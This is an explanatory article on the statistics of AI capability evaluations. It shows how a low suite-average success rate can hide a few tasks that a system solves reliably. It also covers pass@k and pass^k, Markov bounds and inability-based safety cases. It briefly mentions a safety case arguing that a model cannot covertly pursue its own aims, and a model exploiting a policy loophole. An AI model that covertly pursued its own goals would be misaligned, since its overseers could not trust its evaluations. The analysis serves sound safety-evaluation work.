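# How low average success rates hide reliably solved tasks in AI capability evaluations

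## How a suite score is made and what an inability claim asks of it

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do. The evaluator assembles a suite of tasks related to one ability, such as finding security holes in software, runs the system on each task one or more times, and scores every attempt as a success or a failure. The published result is often a single number, the average success rate over the suite. A system can score close to zero by failing nearly every attempt on every task, or by solving a few tasks nearly every time and the rest never, so a low score is not necessarily reassuring when the ability is dangerous.

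Suppose a system attempts each of the 50 tasks in a suite ten times and succeeds in 20 of the 500 attempts, an average of 4%. Those 20 successes could be spread across the tasks in at least three patterns.

In pattern A, every task has the same 0.04 chance of success on each attempt, and the 20 successes would typically be scattered at random over about 17 tasks. In pattern B, the system solves two tasks in all ten attempts and never solves the other 48. In pattern C, it solves one task in all ten attempts, ten tasks once each, and the other 39 never.

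| Successes in ten attempts | Tasks in pattern A (typical outcome) | Tasks in pattern B | Tasks in pattern C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 14 | 0 | 10 |
| 0 | 33 | 48 | 39 |
| Average over the suite | 4% | 4% | 4% |

A task is reliably solved if the system's chance of success on it is at least 0.9. This cut-off is a convention. Ten successes in ten attempts are evidence that a task meets it, but not proof, because a system with a 0.8 chance of success would also get ten in a row about one time in nine. Going by the counts, pattern B has two reliably solved tasks, pattern C has one and pattern A has none.

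### From attempt to suite mean

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, calls one run of the system on one task a "trial", and Milletarì and Kundu's *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) calls it a "sample". This section uses "attempt" for both. Turning attempts into a suite score takes three steps, each of which loses some information.

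The first step is grading, which reduces an AI agent's attempt, often a long string of tool calls, messages and corrections, to a one or a zero. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a suite of customer-service tasks in which an agent talks to a simulated customer and changes records in a database. Its grader checks whether the final database matches the one correct outcome and whether the agent's replies contain the required facts. This is fast and objective, but an agent can still get a one after breaking the shop's rules, for example by processing a return without first asking the customer to confirm. A zero is even less specific, since it can mean a near miss, a complete failure or a machine that crashed halfway through.

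Next, the evaluator divides successes by attempts for each task to get the observed success rate, an estimate of the task's true success probability, p. This rate omits the sample size, so one success in ten attempts and twenty in two hundred both give 0.1, though the second estimate is much more precise. Observed rates also vary more than the true probabilities. As Milletarì and Kundu point out, tasks with identical probabilities can have different observed rates after a limited number of attempts. In Pattern A, for example, tasks with the same true probability of 0.04 have observed rates of 0, 0.1 and 0.2.

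The last step is to average the task rates into the suite mean. The mean is the same for all three patterns, so it doesn't show which tasks succeeded or how unevenly the successes were spread. When each task has the same number of attempts, the average of the 50 task rates equals 20 successes divided by 500 attempts, so an evaluator can calculate the 4% without looking at any task rate.

Standard software averages scores by default. Inspect, the evaluation framework of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), combines scores first across the repeated attempts at each task and then across tasks, according to UK AISI's *Best Practices for Evaluations*. The first step uses the mean unless the evaluator chooses another method, and the log viewer then lists the whole evaluation under one headline number, according to UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics*. One alternative setting replaces the ten scores on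 a task with the most common score. With that setting, pattern A would typically score 0%, pattern B 4% and pattern C 2%. The three patterns therefore look the same under the default because of how the scores are summarised, and the difference is still visible in the scores for individual attempts.

Real suites do have this kind of spread. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) reports that Codex, OpenAI's early programming model, solved 28.8% of 164 short Python problems with one sample each. For three problems printed in the paper, the model's chances of passing the tests on a single sample were 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. The 28.8% average would be a badly wrong estimate for the first and the third.

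Readers often take a further step themselves, from these 50 tasks to the ability in general. The US standards agency NIST separates the two targets, using "benchmark accuracy" for performance on the questions actually in the suite and "generalized accuracy" for performance across the wider universe of similar questions. The patterns differ in how well they support the wider claim. If the tasks are independent draws from a larger population, the variance of the suite mean as an estimate for that population is, in Milletarì and Kundu's derivation, (τ² + E[p(1 − p)]/N)/M. Here M is the number of tasks, N the number of attempts at each, τ² the variance of p between tasks, and E[p(1 − p)] the average over tasks of the noise in a single attempt. In pattern A, τ² is zero and the standard error comes to about 0.9 percentage points. In pattern B, taking the observed rates at face value, all of the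 variance lies between tasks and the standard error is about 2.8 points. More attempts at the same 50 tasks would shrink the first figure and leave the second where it is. (Evaluators usually pick tasks by hand, so the assumption of independent draws is generous to begin with.)

### What the probability is a probability of

The value of p depends on the task, the model, its tools, its budget of time and computing power, and the grader, so it doesn't measure the task's difficulty alone. Milletarì and Kundu define p only for a fixed agent configuration and a fixed grader. While all these conditions stay fixed, p is a constant, generally an unknown one, even though the outcome can vary from one attempt to the next. If the evaluator changes any of them, p can change too.

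The resource budget also affects the score. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, engineers ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, a suite of technical jobs such as building a Linux kernel from source, under six resource settings, from strict enforcement of the recommended processor and memory limits to no limits at all. They kept the model, the tasks and the harness (the software that feeds a model its tools and runs it in a loop) the same. The success rate rose by 6 percentage points from the tightest setting to the loosest. Up to three times the recommended resources, the increase mostly prevented crashes, and most of the attempts that had crashed would have failed anyway. Above that, the system began to solve problems it could not solve before.

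In one Terminal-Bench task, for example, the AI must fit a Bayesian network, a kind of statistical model, to some data. Some AI models start by installing the usual Python data-science packages, and under a tight memory limit they run out of memory before writing any of the solution. Others write the mathematics from scratch with Python's standard library and never reach the limit. For a model that installs the packages, p on this task depends heavily on how much memory is allotted. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, a suite of software bug fixes, where five times the baseline memory added 1.54 points over 227 problems with ten attempts each.

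Graders also affect p, sometimes reducing it to zero. Anthropic describes a flight-booking task on which its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and got the customer a better result than the intended one, but the grader marked the attempt as a failure. Anthropic also warns in the same guide that when a frontier model fails every one of many attempts at a task, the task is usually broken. In one example, the tests require a script to be at a particular file path that the instructions don't give. Some of the 48 unsolved tasks in pattern B could be broken too. If ten were, the mean over the 40 working tasks would be 5%, with no change in the system.

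### pass@k and pass^k

An evaluator with repeated attempts can do more than average them. Two measures are in common use, and their names are unhelpfully alike.

pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so for one task

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Evaluators use pass@k to find out whether a system can solve a task at all, given repeated attempts and some way to recognise a correct result. It suits programming because unit tests can identify a working program. Chen and colleagues found that Codex solved 28.8% of problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100.

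pass^k ("pass hat k") is the chance that all k attempts succeed, which for one task is

pass^k = p^k.

Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k for work such as customer service, where the agent has to handle the same request correctly every time. On their retail tasks, OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of single attempts, but its pass^8, the average chance of succeeding on all eight attempts at a task, was about 25%.

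At k = 1, pass@k and pass^k both equal p. As k grows they diverge, and they do so quickly when p is near the middle of the range. At p = 0.5 and k = 10, pass@k is 99.9% and pass^k is 0.1%. Anthropic describes this divergence as the general rule, but it doesn't occur when p is exactly 0 or 1, because both measures then stay at 0% or 100% for every k. When p is close to 0 or 1, mostly one measure changes. With ten attempts, a task from pattern A (p = 0.04) has a pass@10 of 34% and a pass^10 of almost 0%, while a task with p = 0.9 has a pass@10 of almost 100% and a pass^10 of 35%.

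For a whole suite, the evaluator calculates the measure for each task and then averages the results. Putting the suite's mean success rate into either formula generally gives the wrong number.

Evaluators don't know p, so they estimate both measures from n attempts with c successes. The standard estimators consider every possible group of k attempts from the n. The share of groups containing at least one success estimates pass@k, and the share containing only successes estimates pass^k. The formulas are 1 − (n − c choose k)/(n choose k) and (c choose k)/(n choose k), respectively. Substituting c/n for p is simpler but biased for k above 1, giving estimates that are on average too low for pass@k and too high for pass^k. For a task in pattern C that was solved once in ten attempts, half of all groups of five include the success, so the standard estimate of pass@5 is 0.5, while substituting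 c/n gives 0.41. No pair of attempts contains two successes, so the standard estimate of pass^2 is zero.

### The inability argument

An inability argument is the claim that an AI system is safe in some respect because it could not cause the harm even with every safeguard removed. In the usual form, set out in *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024), experts first list the strategies by which the system, or people using it, could cause the harm. Trying those strategies for real would be dangerous, so the experts design proxy tasks, which *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) describes as concrete tasks that are feasible to test and on which performance correlates with the ability in question. If the worry is that a system could earn money and copy itself across the internet, one proxy might be using a browser to open an account on Mechanical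 Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. If any system able to carry out the strategy would succeed at the proxy, then a system that fails the proxy cannot carry out the strategy. A low score on proxy tasks therefore counts as evidence of safety, provided other premises hold, including that the evaluators elicited the system's best performance.

Developers do argue this way. Google DeepMind has publicly made the case that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own aims. One branch of that case cites evaluations on proxy tasks, according to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). The argument depends on low scores, which are becoming rarer in some areas. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's model had saturated most of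 the company's autonomy evaluations, so the company based its judgement of the model's capabilities mainly on a survey of 16 staff members.

Where models still score low, an inability claim can rest on the score for a whole suite of tasks. The template by Goemans and colleagues starts from the claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk and breaks it down into statements that a test can settle. One example is that the system did not score higher than a "Cybersecurity Apprentice" on a suite of vulnerability-discovery tasks. The tasks are capture-the-flag challenges, where the solver must find a string of characters hidden in a target system, and the threshold is based on how well people at that skill level do on the same suite. Suppose the apprentices averaged 15% and the score is the suite mean. A system at 4% would then fall below the threshold whether its results followed pattern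 A, B or C.

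## What a low average rules out, and what it leaves open

A suite mean of 4% limits how many tasks a system can solve reliably. The mean times the number of tasks is the sum of the per-task success probabilities, which is also the expected number of successes with one attempt at each task. In the 50-task example, the sum is 2. Three tasks with success probabilities of at least 0.9 would bring the sum to at least 2.7, so the system can solve at most two tasks that reliably.

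In a suite of N tasks with mean success probability m, at most N × m / t tasks can have a success probability of t or more. This is Markov's inequality, which requires only that no success probability is negative. A curve in *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the bound. For every threshold τ between 0 and 1, the curve plots Cover@τ, the share of tasks with a success probability of at least τ, and the paper shows that the area under the curve equals m. Because the curve never rises as τ increases, a rectangle of width t and height Cover@t fits under it. The rectangle's area, which is t times the share of tasks at or above t, therefore can't exceed m.

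The mean alone doesn't give a tighter limit, because two tasks at 0.9, with another 0.2 spread over the remaining 48, average exactly 4%. The mean guarantees only that at least one task has p of m or more, since the tasks can't all be below their average. With a mean of 4% on 50 tasks, the best task's p could be anywhere from 0.04, as in pattern A, to 1, as in patterns B and C.

A low average rules out any reliably solved task, meaning one with a success rate of at least 90%, only if the success rates of all the tasks sum to less than 0.9. For 50 tasks, that requires a mean below 0.9/50 = 1.8%, and the cut-off is lower for larger suites.

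| Tasks in the suite | Mean below which no task can reach 0.9 | Most tasks that can reach 0.9 at a mean of 1% | At a mean of 4% | At a mean of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.5% | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 50 | 1.8% | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| 100 | 0.9% | 1 | 4 | 11 |
| 500 | 0.18% | 5 | 22 | 55 |

If the average success rate is 4%, a suite of 20 tasks can't include any reliably solved task, while a suite of 500 can include up to 22. The same low average is therefore less reassuring about individual tasks when the suite is larger, even though a larger suite is better for estimating average ability.

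It is also hard to score below the cut-offs. If an evaluator runs each task once and the system solves only one, the observed mean is 1/N, which is above 0.9/N for every N. A non-zero score from a single pass therefore never rules out a reliably solved task. Even a score of zero doesn't rule one out, since a system fails a task with p = 0.9 one time in ten.

Impossible tasks add nothing to the sum of success rates but still count in the average, so removing them from a suite raises the cut-off. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) uses InterCode CTF, a suite of 100 hacking challenges from a contest for high-school students, but excludes ten as unsolvable. Removing them raises the cut-off from 0.9% to 1.0%. The paper's other suite has 200 challenges from a New York University contest, so its cut-off is 0.45%.

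Averages for parts of a suite give a tighter limit than one average for the whole. The evaluation in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) also has 50 hacking challenges, of which 2 are trivial, 8 easy, 28 medium and 12 hard. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of them, including one hard challenge. For the 12 hard challenges, the cut-off is 0.9/12 = 7.5%. Suppose a model averaged 4% over all 50 challenges and 5% over the hard ones. The overall average would allow for up to two reliably solved tasks, but neither could be hard, because 5% is below the 7.5% cut-off.

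Real systems seem to vary a lot in how close they come to the maximum share of reliably solved tasks that their average allows, judging by one set of mathematics results. Dragoi and colleagues tested a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on five kinds of mathematics problem before and after various forms of reinforcement learning, and reported the share of problems with an observed success rate of at least 0.8. Before this training, the model averaged 8.3%, so at most 10.4% of problems could have reached that level, and 1.1% did. After training with a method called GSPO, it averaged 18.0%, which allows at most 22.5%, and 15.4% of problems reached that level. Another method, GRPO, gave almost the same average, 17.9%, but only 12.0% of problems reached that level.

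### The most that tasks can differ

The mean m also limits the variance of p, which measures how widely the tasks' success probabilities spread around m. Since p is between 0 and 1, p² is at most p, with equality only at 0 and 1, so the average of p² over the tasks is at most m. The variance equals that average minus m², so it is at most m − m², or m(1 − m). A suite reaches this maximum only when every task's success probability is exactly 0 or 1.

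For a mean success rate of 4%, the maximum variance across tasks is 0.0384. Pattern A has a variance of zero. If the observed rates in patterns B and C are the true probabilities, B has the maximum variance and C has a variance of 0.0204, a little over half the maximum.

As the mean success rate falls, the maximum standard deviation of p, the success rate on each task, shrinks in percentage points but grows relative to the mean. At a mean of 50%, the standard deviation can be at most 50 percentage points, the same as the mean. At 4% it can be at most about 20 points, five times the mean, and at 1% it can be about ten times the mean. A near-zero average is therefore compatible with very large relative differences between tasks.

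The maximum, m(1 − m), is also the variance of the outcome when the system attempts a randomly chosen task once, with success scored as one and failure as zero. This variance is the same in every pattern because the probability of success is always m. The formula by Milletarì and Kundu splits it into two components, the variance of p between tasks and the average of p(1 − p). In pattern C, differences between tasks account for 53% of the total, a share that statisticians call the intraclass correlation.

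An evaluator who makes one attempt per task sees only the total number of successes, and so can determine only the mean success rate. Singh and Singh (2026) prove a general version of this in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*. They treat tasks as random draws and pool the success counts. If p is a task's success probability, the counts from n attempts per task determine the averages of p, p² and so on up to p^n, and in general nothing beyond those, however many tasks the suite has.

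Extreme cases such as pattern B are exceptions. If the average of p² equals the average of p, then p must be zero or one for every task, so two attempts per task would in principle be enough to determine the whole distribution.

### The chance of succeeding again

Suppose the system has just succeeded on a task picked at random. The repeat success rate is the chance that it succeeds on a second attempt at the same task. Two successes in a row have an average probability equal to the mean of p², and one success has probability m, so

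repeat success rate = (mean of p²) / (mean of p).

The repeat success rate equals the average of p, with each task weighted by the number of successes it produces. In pattern C, half the successes come from the task with p = 1 and half from the ten tasks with p = 0.1, so the rate is halfway between 1 and 0.1, or 0.55. It is 0.04 in pattern A and 1 in pattern B.

The repeat success rate can never exceed P, the success probability of the best task. Every task has a success probability p ≤ P, so p² ≤ P × p. Summing over the tasks, the total of p² is at most P times the total of p. The repeat success rate is the first total divided by the second, so it is at most P. If it is 0.9 or more, at least one task is reliably solved, even if nobody knows which.

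A repeat success rate near 0.5, like a low mean, doesn't show whether a model solves any task reliably. A model with a success rate of 0.5 on four tasks and zero on the other 46 has a mean of 4% and a repeat success rate of 0.5, but it solves no task reliably. A model that always solves one task and has a success rate of about 0.02 on each of the other 49 also has a mean of 4%, and its repeat success rate is 0.51.

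A third attempt at each task makes it possible to estimate the chance of another success after two in a row. This chance is the mean of p³ divided by the mean of p², and the same proof shows that it is a lower bound on P. In pattern C it is 0.92, which is enough to establish that a reliably solved task exists. The mean of p² also tightens the upper limit on the number of such tasks. Markov's inequality applies to p² as well as to p, so at most N × (mean of p²) / t² tasks can have p of t or more. With t = 0.9, this gives 0.1 for pattern A, 2.5 for pattern B and 1.4 for pattern C. Rounded down to whole tasks, these are the correct counts of 0, 2 and 1, whereas the mean alone allowed two in every case.

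The reasoning above assumes true probabilities. Using observed rates instead biases the repeat success rate upwards, as Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026) point out for pass^k in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*. For example, pattern A would typically produce three tasks with two successes in ten attempts and fourteen tasks with one. Those counts give a repeat success rate of 0.13, while the true value is 0.04. The section on repeated attempts covers better estimators.

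A failed attempt lowers the expected chance of success on the next try. *The Retry Tax* (Huang, 2026) studies services that retry failed tasks from the original prompt in a clean workspace. Suppose half the tasks have a success probability p of 0.9 and half have p = 0.1. The easier half accounts for only a tenth of the failures, so the average chance of success on a second try is 0.18, down from 0.5 on the first. In Huang's formula, the mean of p falls by its variance divided by 1 − m after a failure and rises by its variance divided by m after a success, where m is the mean before the attempt.

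When the mean is low, a success changes the estimate for a task much more than a failure does. In pattern C, a success raises the expected chance of success on that task from 4% to 55%, while a failure lowers it from 4% to about 2%.

### Why a flat pass@k curve can mean reliable success

As k increases, the three patterns quickly produce different values of pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, and pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed.

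| Measure | Pattern A | Pattern B | Pattern C |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| pass@2 | 7.8% | 4% | 5.8% |
| pass@10 | 34% | 4% | 15% |
| pass@100 | 98% | 4% | 22% |
| pass^2 | 0.16% | 4% | 2.2% |
| pass^10 | almost 0 | 4% | 2% |
| Repeat success rate | 0.04 | 1 | 0.55 |

Pattern B has a pass@k of 4% for every k because two tasks are always solved on the first attempt and the other 48 are never solved. A reader who sees that more attempts don't help could easily take this as a sign of weakness and overlook the two reliably solved tasks.

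If a second attempt adds little relative to the original score, the system must solve some tasks reliably. The gain, pass@2 minus pass@1, equals the average of p(1 − p), where p is the success rate on a task. If the gain is zero, the system solves each task either every time or never, so a non-zero score must come from tasks it solves every time. More generally, the repeat success rate equals 1 − gain/pass@1. If a second attempt adds less than a tenth of the original score, say by raising it from 4% to less than 4.4%, the repeat success rate is above 0.9 and the system reliably solves at least one task.

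The calculation needs only two published numbers. Huang reports that one configuration of OpenHands, a coding agent, completed 59.7% of 500 software tasks with one attempt and 66.1% with up to two. The 6.4-point gain puts the repeat success rate at about 0.89.

The flat stretch has to start at k = 1, though. Four tasks at 0.5 give 4% after one attempt, 6% after two and 7.75% after five, and the curve is then practically flat at 8%, even though no task is reliably solved. *UniCode* (2025), a suite of programming problems, reports a late plateau like this. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 66.1% of the problems with one attempt and 83.5% with eight, and a ninth and tenth attempt added nothing. The paper reasonably attributes the plateau to diminishing returns. The rise before it shows that the model solves many of the problems only some of the time.

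Slowing gains don't distinguish these patterns either, because they occur in every suite that has any gains. In pattern A, the second attempt adds 3.8 points and the tenth adds 2.8, even though all the tasks are identical. The hacking agent in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* also improved significantly with repeated attempts, at a slowing rate. A rising curve like that rules out a pure pattern B, but a mixed suite such as pattern C could still include a few reliably solved tasks.

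A related misreading is possible when a system gets several tries within one run. In the hacking tests of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), an agent could submit up to three answers per challenge, and 83 of the 90 successes came on the first submission. The report attributes this to agents failing to correct themselves. They may well fail at that. But runs that get as far as a second submission are disproportionately runs on challenges the agent can't do, so later submissions would rarely succeed even if self-correction were decent. (Submissions within one run aren't independent attempts, so the formulas for pass@k don't apply to them.)

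Comparisons between systems can go wrong in the same way. Suppose further training turned a system with pattern A into one that solves three tasks every time and the other 47 never. Its pass@1 would rise from 4% to 6% while its pass@10 fell from 34% to 6%, so judged by pass@10 alone, the trained system would seem less capable. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) attributes to this kind of polarisation a result that has puzzled researchers, in which reinforcement learning improves a model's score at small k and lowers it at large k.

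Pass@k has this blind spot by construction. Dragoi and colleagues prove that it is a weighted average of their Cover@τ curve, with weights k(1 − τ)^(k−1) that concentrate near zero as k grows. Under these weights, thresholds above 0.9 account for 10% of the total at k = 1 and one part in ten billion at k = 10. For pass^k, the weights are kτ^(k−1), which concentrate near one as k grows, and thresholds above 0.9 account for about 65% of the total at k = 10.

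### Why the formulas fail on the suite mean

The single-task formulas work on a suite mean only when every task has the same p, as in pattern A. With m = 0.04 and k = 10, they give a pass@10 of 34% and a pass^10 of about one in a hundred trillion, whatever the pattern. Those results are badly wrong for patterns B and C.

When p varies across tasks and k is 2 or more, applying the formula to the average p overestimates pass@k and underestimates pass^k. For pass@k, this happens because 1 − (1 − p)^k rises steeply when p is small and flattens out as p approaches one. With ten attempts, raising a task's p from 0 to 0.04 adds 34 points to its pass@10, while raising it from 0.96 to 1 adds practically nothing. Extra attempts therefore add less when a fixed total of success probability is concentrated on a few tasks. The error for pass^k is reversed because p^k is flat near zero and steepens as p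 approaches one.

The general rule is Jensen's inequality. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) applies it to prompts on which a model had the same success rate before reinforcement learning but different rates afterwards. Pass@k is lower for these prompts than it would be if every rate had changed by the average amount, and the gap grows with k.

The formulas' errors are large on real data. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times on each of 500 software bug fixes. One agent, the model DeepSWE-preview in the R2E-Gym framework, succeeded on 34.4% of attempts. From that mean, the formulas predict a pass@5 of 88% and a pass^5 of 0.5%. The actual pass@5 was 52.9%, lower than predicted by a factor of 1.7, and the actual pass^5 was 15.5%, higher by a factor of about 30.

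The second error gets worse as the mean falls. Someone who calculated pass^10 from a mean of 4% would conclude that ten successes in a row are practically impossible, but in pattern B the system succeeds ten times in a row on two of the 50 tasks.

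## Why success rates gather near zero and one

A 4% average is consistent with pattern B, but the average alone isn't enough to tell whether real systems behave that way. That depends on what makes a task easy or hard for a particular system. Several mechanisms push success probabilities towards zero or one. Some produce a bimodal distribution, with peaks near zero and one, while others produce a skewed distribution, with most tasks near zero and a thin tail towards one.

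### Difficulty varies more than luck

Exam designers use item response theory to put test-takers and questions on one scale. In its logistic model, the chance of success depends on the gap between ability θ and difficulty b:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

When ability equals difficulty, p is 0.5. The slope, a, sets how fast p changes around that point. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) explains that if a task has a high slope, a small gain in ability greatly improves the odds of success. The simplest version, the Rasch model, gives every task the same slope.

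The formula gives p = 0.9 when a(θ − b) is about 2.2, and p = 0.1 when it is about −2.2. Tasks with success probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 therefore have difficulties b within an interval about 4.4/a wide. If difficulties are spread evenly over a range of width W and the system's ability θ lies well inside that range, the fraction of tasks in this interval is about 4.4/(aW).

*OpenGameEval* (2026), a suite of programming tasks in a game engine, supplies numbers for an illustration. Its 84 core tasks range in difficulty from −2.2 to +3.1, so W is 5.3, and their median slope is 1.96. If the difficulties were evenly spread and every task had the median slope, 42% of tasks would fall between 0.1 and 0.9. Success probabilities spread evenly from zero to one would put 80% there. (The slope means nothing by itself. Multiplying every ability and difficulty by five and dividing every slope by five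 leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so only the product aW matters.)

The other 58% cluster near zero and one because the logistic curve is steep in the middle and flat on both sides, so even large differences in difficulty among very easy or very hard tasks barely change p. If difficulty is spread evenly, tasks are about 25 times as dense around p = 0.99 or p = 0.01 as around p = 0.5.

This calculation applies only when the system's ability is well inside the range of task difficulties, and a system with a 4% average is usually near the easy end. There, the same model gives the easiest task in the suite a success probability of 1 − e^(−m × aW), where m is the suite mean. With the *OpenGameEval* figures and a mean of 4%, that is only 0.34. For it to reach 0.9, the average would have to rise to about 22%, or the range of difficulty would have to be more than five times as wide. So evenly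 spread difficulties tend to produce a skewed distribution when the average is low. Pattern B requires a gap in the difficulties, with a few tasks far easier for the system than all the rest.

The logistic model fits agent results fairly well. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) fitted one ability per agent and one difficulty per task. The fitted model assigned a randomly chosen success a higher probability than a randomly chosen failure about 94% of the time. That would be hard to achieve if most outcomes were close to coin flips, although the figure comes from the same results the model was fitted to.

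Success rates don't always gather strongly near zero and one. *CWE-bench* (2026) fitted a Rasch model to 250 security tasks, each of which every agent attempted four times. For three tiers of agent, the predicted chance of success on the task of median difficulty was 77%, 61% and 42%, all in the middle of the scale. Even the strongest agent had a predicted chance of success below one half on 66 tasks.

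In these models, "difficulty" covers anything that makes agents fail. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* lists feasibility, strict grading, familiarity and noise among the factors that can affect a fitted difficulty. The models therefore describe how success rates gather near zero and one without explaining why one task is so much harder than another.

### Long tasks multiply small errors

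Length is one explanation. If a task takes n steps, each step succeeds with probability s, and any error ruins the attempt, then p = s^n. Over 50 steps, small differences in s become large differences in p:

| Reliability of each step | Chance of completing 50 steps |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | 8% |
| 0.99 | 61% |
| 0.999 | 95% |

A system can have a success rate near zero on one 50-step task and near one on another, even though it performs the steps of both almost perfectly. *LEAD* (2026), a paper on long reasoning tasks, reports that accuracy falls quickly as sequences get longer, even when each step is simple.

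Differences in task length alone leave few tasks with intermediate success rates only if the lengths vary enormously. If each step succeeds with probability s = 0.99, a 10-step task has a success probability of 0.9 and a 229-step task has a success probability of 0.1, so all tasks between those lengths have intermediate rates.

The formula assumes that the steps are independent, which is often false, and that the agent never recovers from an error. Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, analysed 22 models that had each attempted 108 tool-use tasks three times. For each task, Lee listed the tools used in more than half of the successful attempts and counted a call to any other tool as off-path. After one off-path call, the chance that the next call would also be off-path rose by 22.7 percentage points, from a baseline of 18.1%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) similarly reports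 that earlier errors lead to later ones. Its manual review found signs of this in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 48% on ALFWorld (household chores in a text-based world) and 33% on WebShop (a simulated online shop), although, according to the paper, judging whether a single step was correct is subjective.

Errors that cause more errors lower p only if the agent could otherwise have recovered. If the first error is always fatal, later errors don't change p. Suppose instead that each step fails 5% of the time but the agent notices and repairs 80% of its errors. The effective failure rate drops to 1% per step, and the chance of finishing 50 steps rises from 8% to 61%. A task with clear error messages and reversible actions could therefore have a success rate near one, while an equally long task without them stays near zero.

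Evidence on how well models recover is mixed. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, describes a comparison of three models in which GPT-3.5 corrected 26.8% of its own errors and the most accurate model only 16.7%. Those rates would raise the success rate in the 50-step example from 8% to just 16% and 12%, respectively. GPT-3.5 is old, but newer models also have trouble recovering. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) introduced Thinkingbox-Bench, a suite of 507 business-support tasks in which an agent talks to a simulated user and changes company records. Across 14 models, an average of 80% of failures were cases where the agent didn't recover from a tool error, an unmet precondition or an unsuccessful lookup.

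Task length explains little of the difference in success rates between the suite's five business areas. Hotel-booking tasks need 8.8 actions on average and car-insurance tasks need 4.7, yet the 14 models averaged 40% on booking and only 33% on insurance. Retail tasks are about as short as insurance tasks, but the models averaged 59% on them.

### One missing piece, or one familiar task

To succeed at a task, a system must complete every necessary part. If it lacks something that one part requires, its chance of success is zero however capable it is otherwise, and more attempts don't help.

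Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, gave a small language model questions that required comparing two things, and limited how many times it could search ten paragraphs of text. Success was near zero with no searches and reached a plateau with one or two. With up to five, the model solved 82 of 100 questions at least once in 64 attempts. Other questions required two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then looking up the director's nationality. An agent limited to one search can't use the first result to write a second query, no matter how many attempts it gets.

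The missing piece can also be in the harness. Bjarnason and colleagues ran one model, Devstral-2, on the same 500 software bug fixes in two harnesses. It succeeded on 63.5% of attempts in one and 34.9% in the other. An evaluator who had used only the second could easily have blamed the model for the extra failures.

Familiarity may instead raise success rates. Li and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 69% of retail attempts and 8% of car-insurance attempts. They suggest that models know standard shopping workflows better. That is plausible, but the retail tasks may also be easier, since retail has the shortest policy manual, at 945 words, while the others run from 1,747 to 3,684.

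Leaked solutions are the extreme case of familiarity. If a model memorised the answers to two of 50 tasks during training and could solve none of the others, it would produce exactly pattern B. A model that had mastered two narrow skills would produce the same results. Repeated attempts couldn't distinguish the two explanations, so an evaluator would need to test the model on fresh versions of the two tasks.

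### What reinforcement learning does to the middle

Reinforcement learning can move tasks from the middle of the scale towards one. In GRPO, a common method, a model makes a group of attempts at each training task, and the update makes the more successful kinds of attempt more likely. If all the attempts in a group succeed or all fail, the update has no basis for favoring any of them. For a task with success rate p, the chance that a group of eight attempts includes both successes and failures is 1 − p^8 − (1 − p)^8. This is 99% when p = 0.5, 28% when p = 0.04, and under 1% when p = 0.001. Training therefore tends to make the model more reliable on other tasks while leaving its success rates on the hardest ones largely unchanged.

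Li and colleagues chose their training tasks accordingly. They ran the base model, Qwen3.8-27B, on a larger pool of candidates, estimated its success probability on each, and dropped tasks that it would probably solve less than 8% or more than 90% of the time. They trained on 187 tasks, none of them from the test suite. Milletarì and Kundu then compared the base and fine-tuned models on all 507 test tasks, with 20 attempts at each:

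| Business area | Mean before | Mean after | Tasks with a higher rate | Tasks with a lower rate | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking support | 47.9% | 62.4% | 69 | 28 | 7 |
| Hotel booking | 53.4% | 62.7% | 62 | 24 | 18 |
| Consulting support | 45.7% | 54.5% | 57 | 30 | 14 |
| Car insurance | 47.9% | 56.5% | 58 | 28 | 14 |
| Retail | 64.0% | 67.9% | 45 | 16 | 37 |

The mean rose in every area and the estimates of pass^k also went up, but pass@20 hardly moved. The 95% confidence intervals for the changes in pass@5 and pass@20 both included zero. Milletarì and Kundu conclude that training mainly made success more consistent on tasks that were already solvable.

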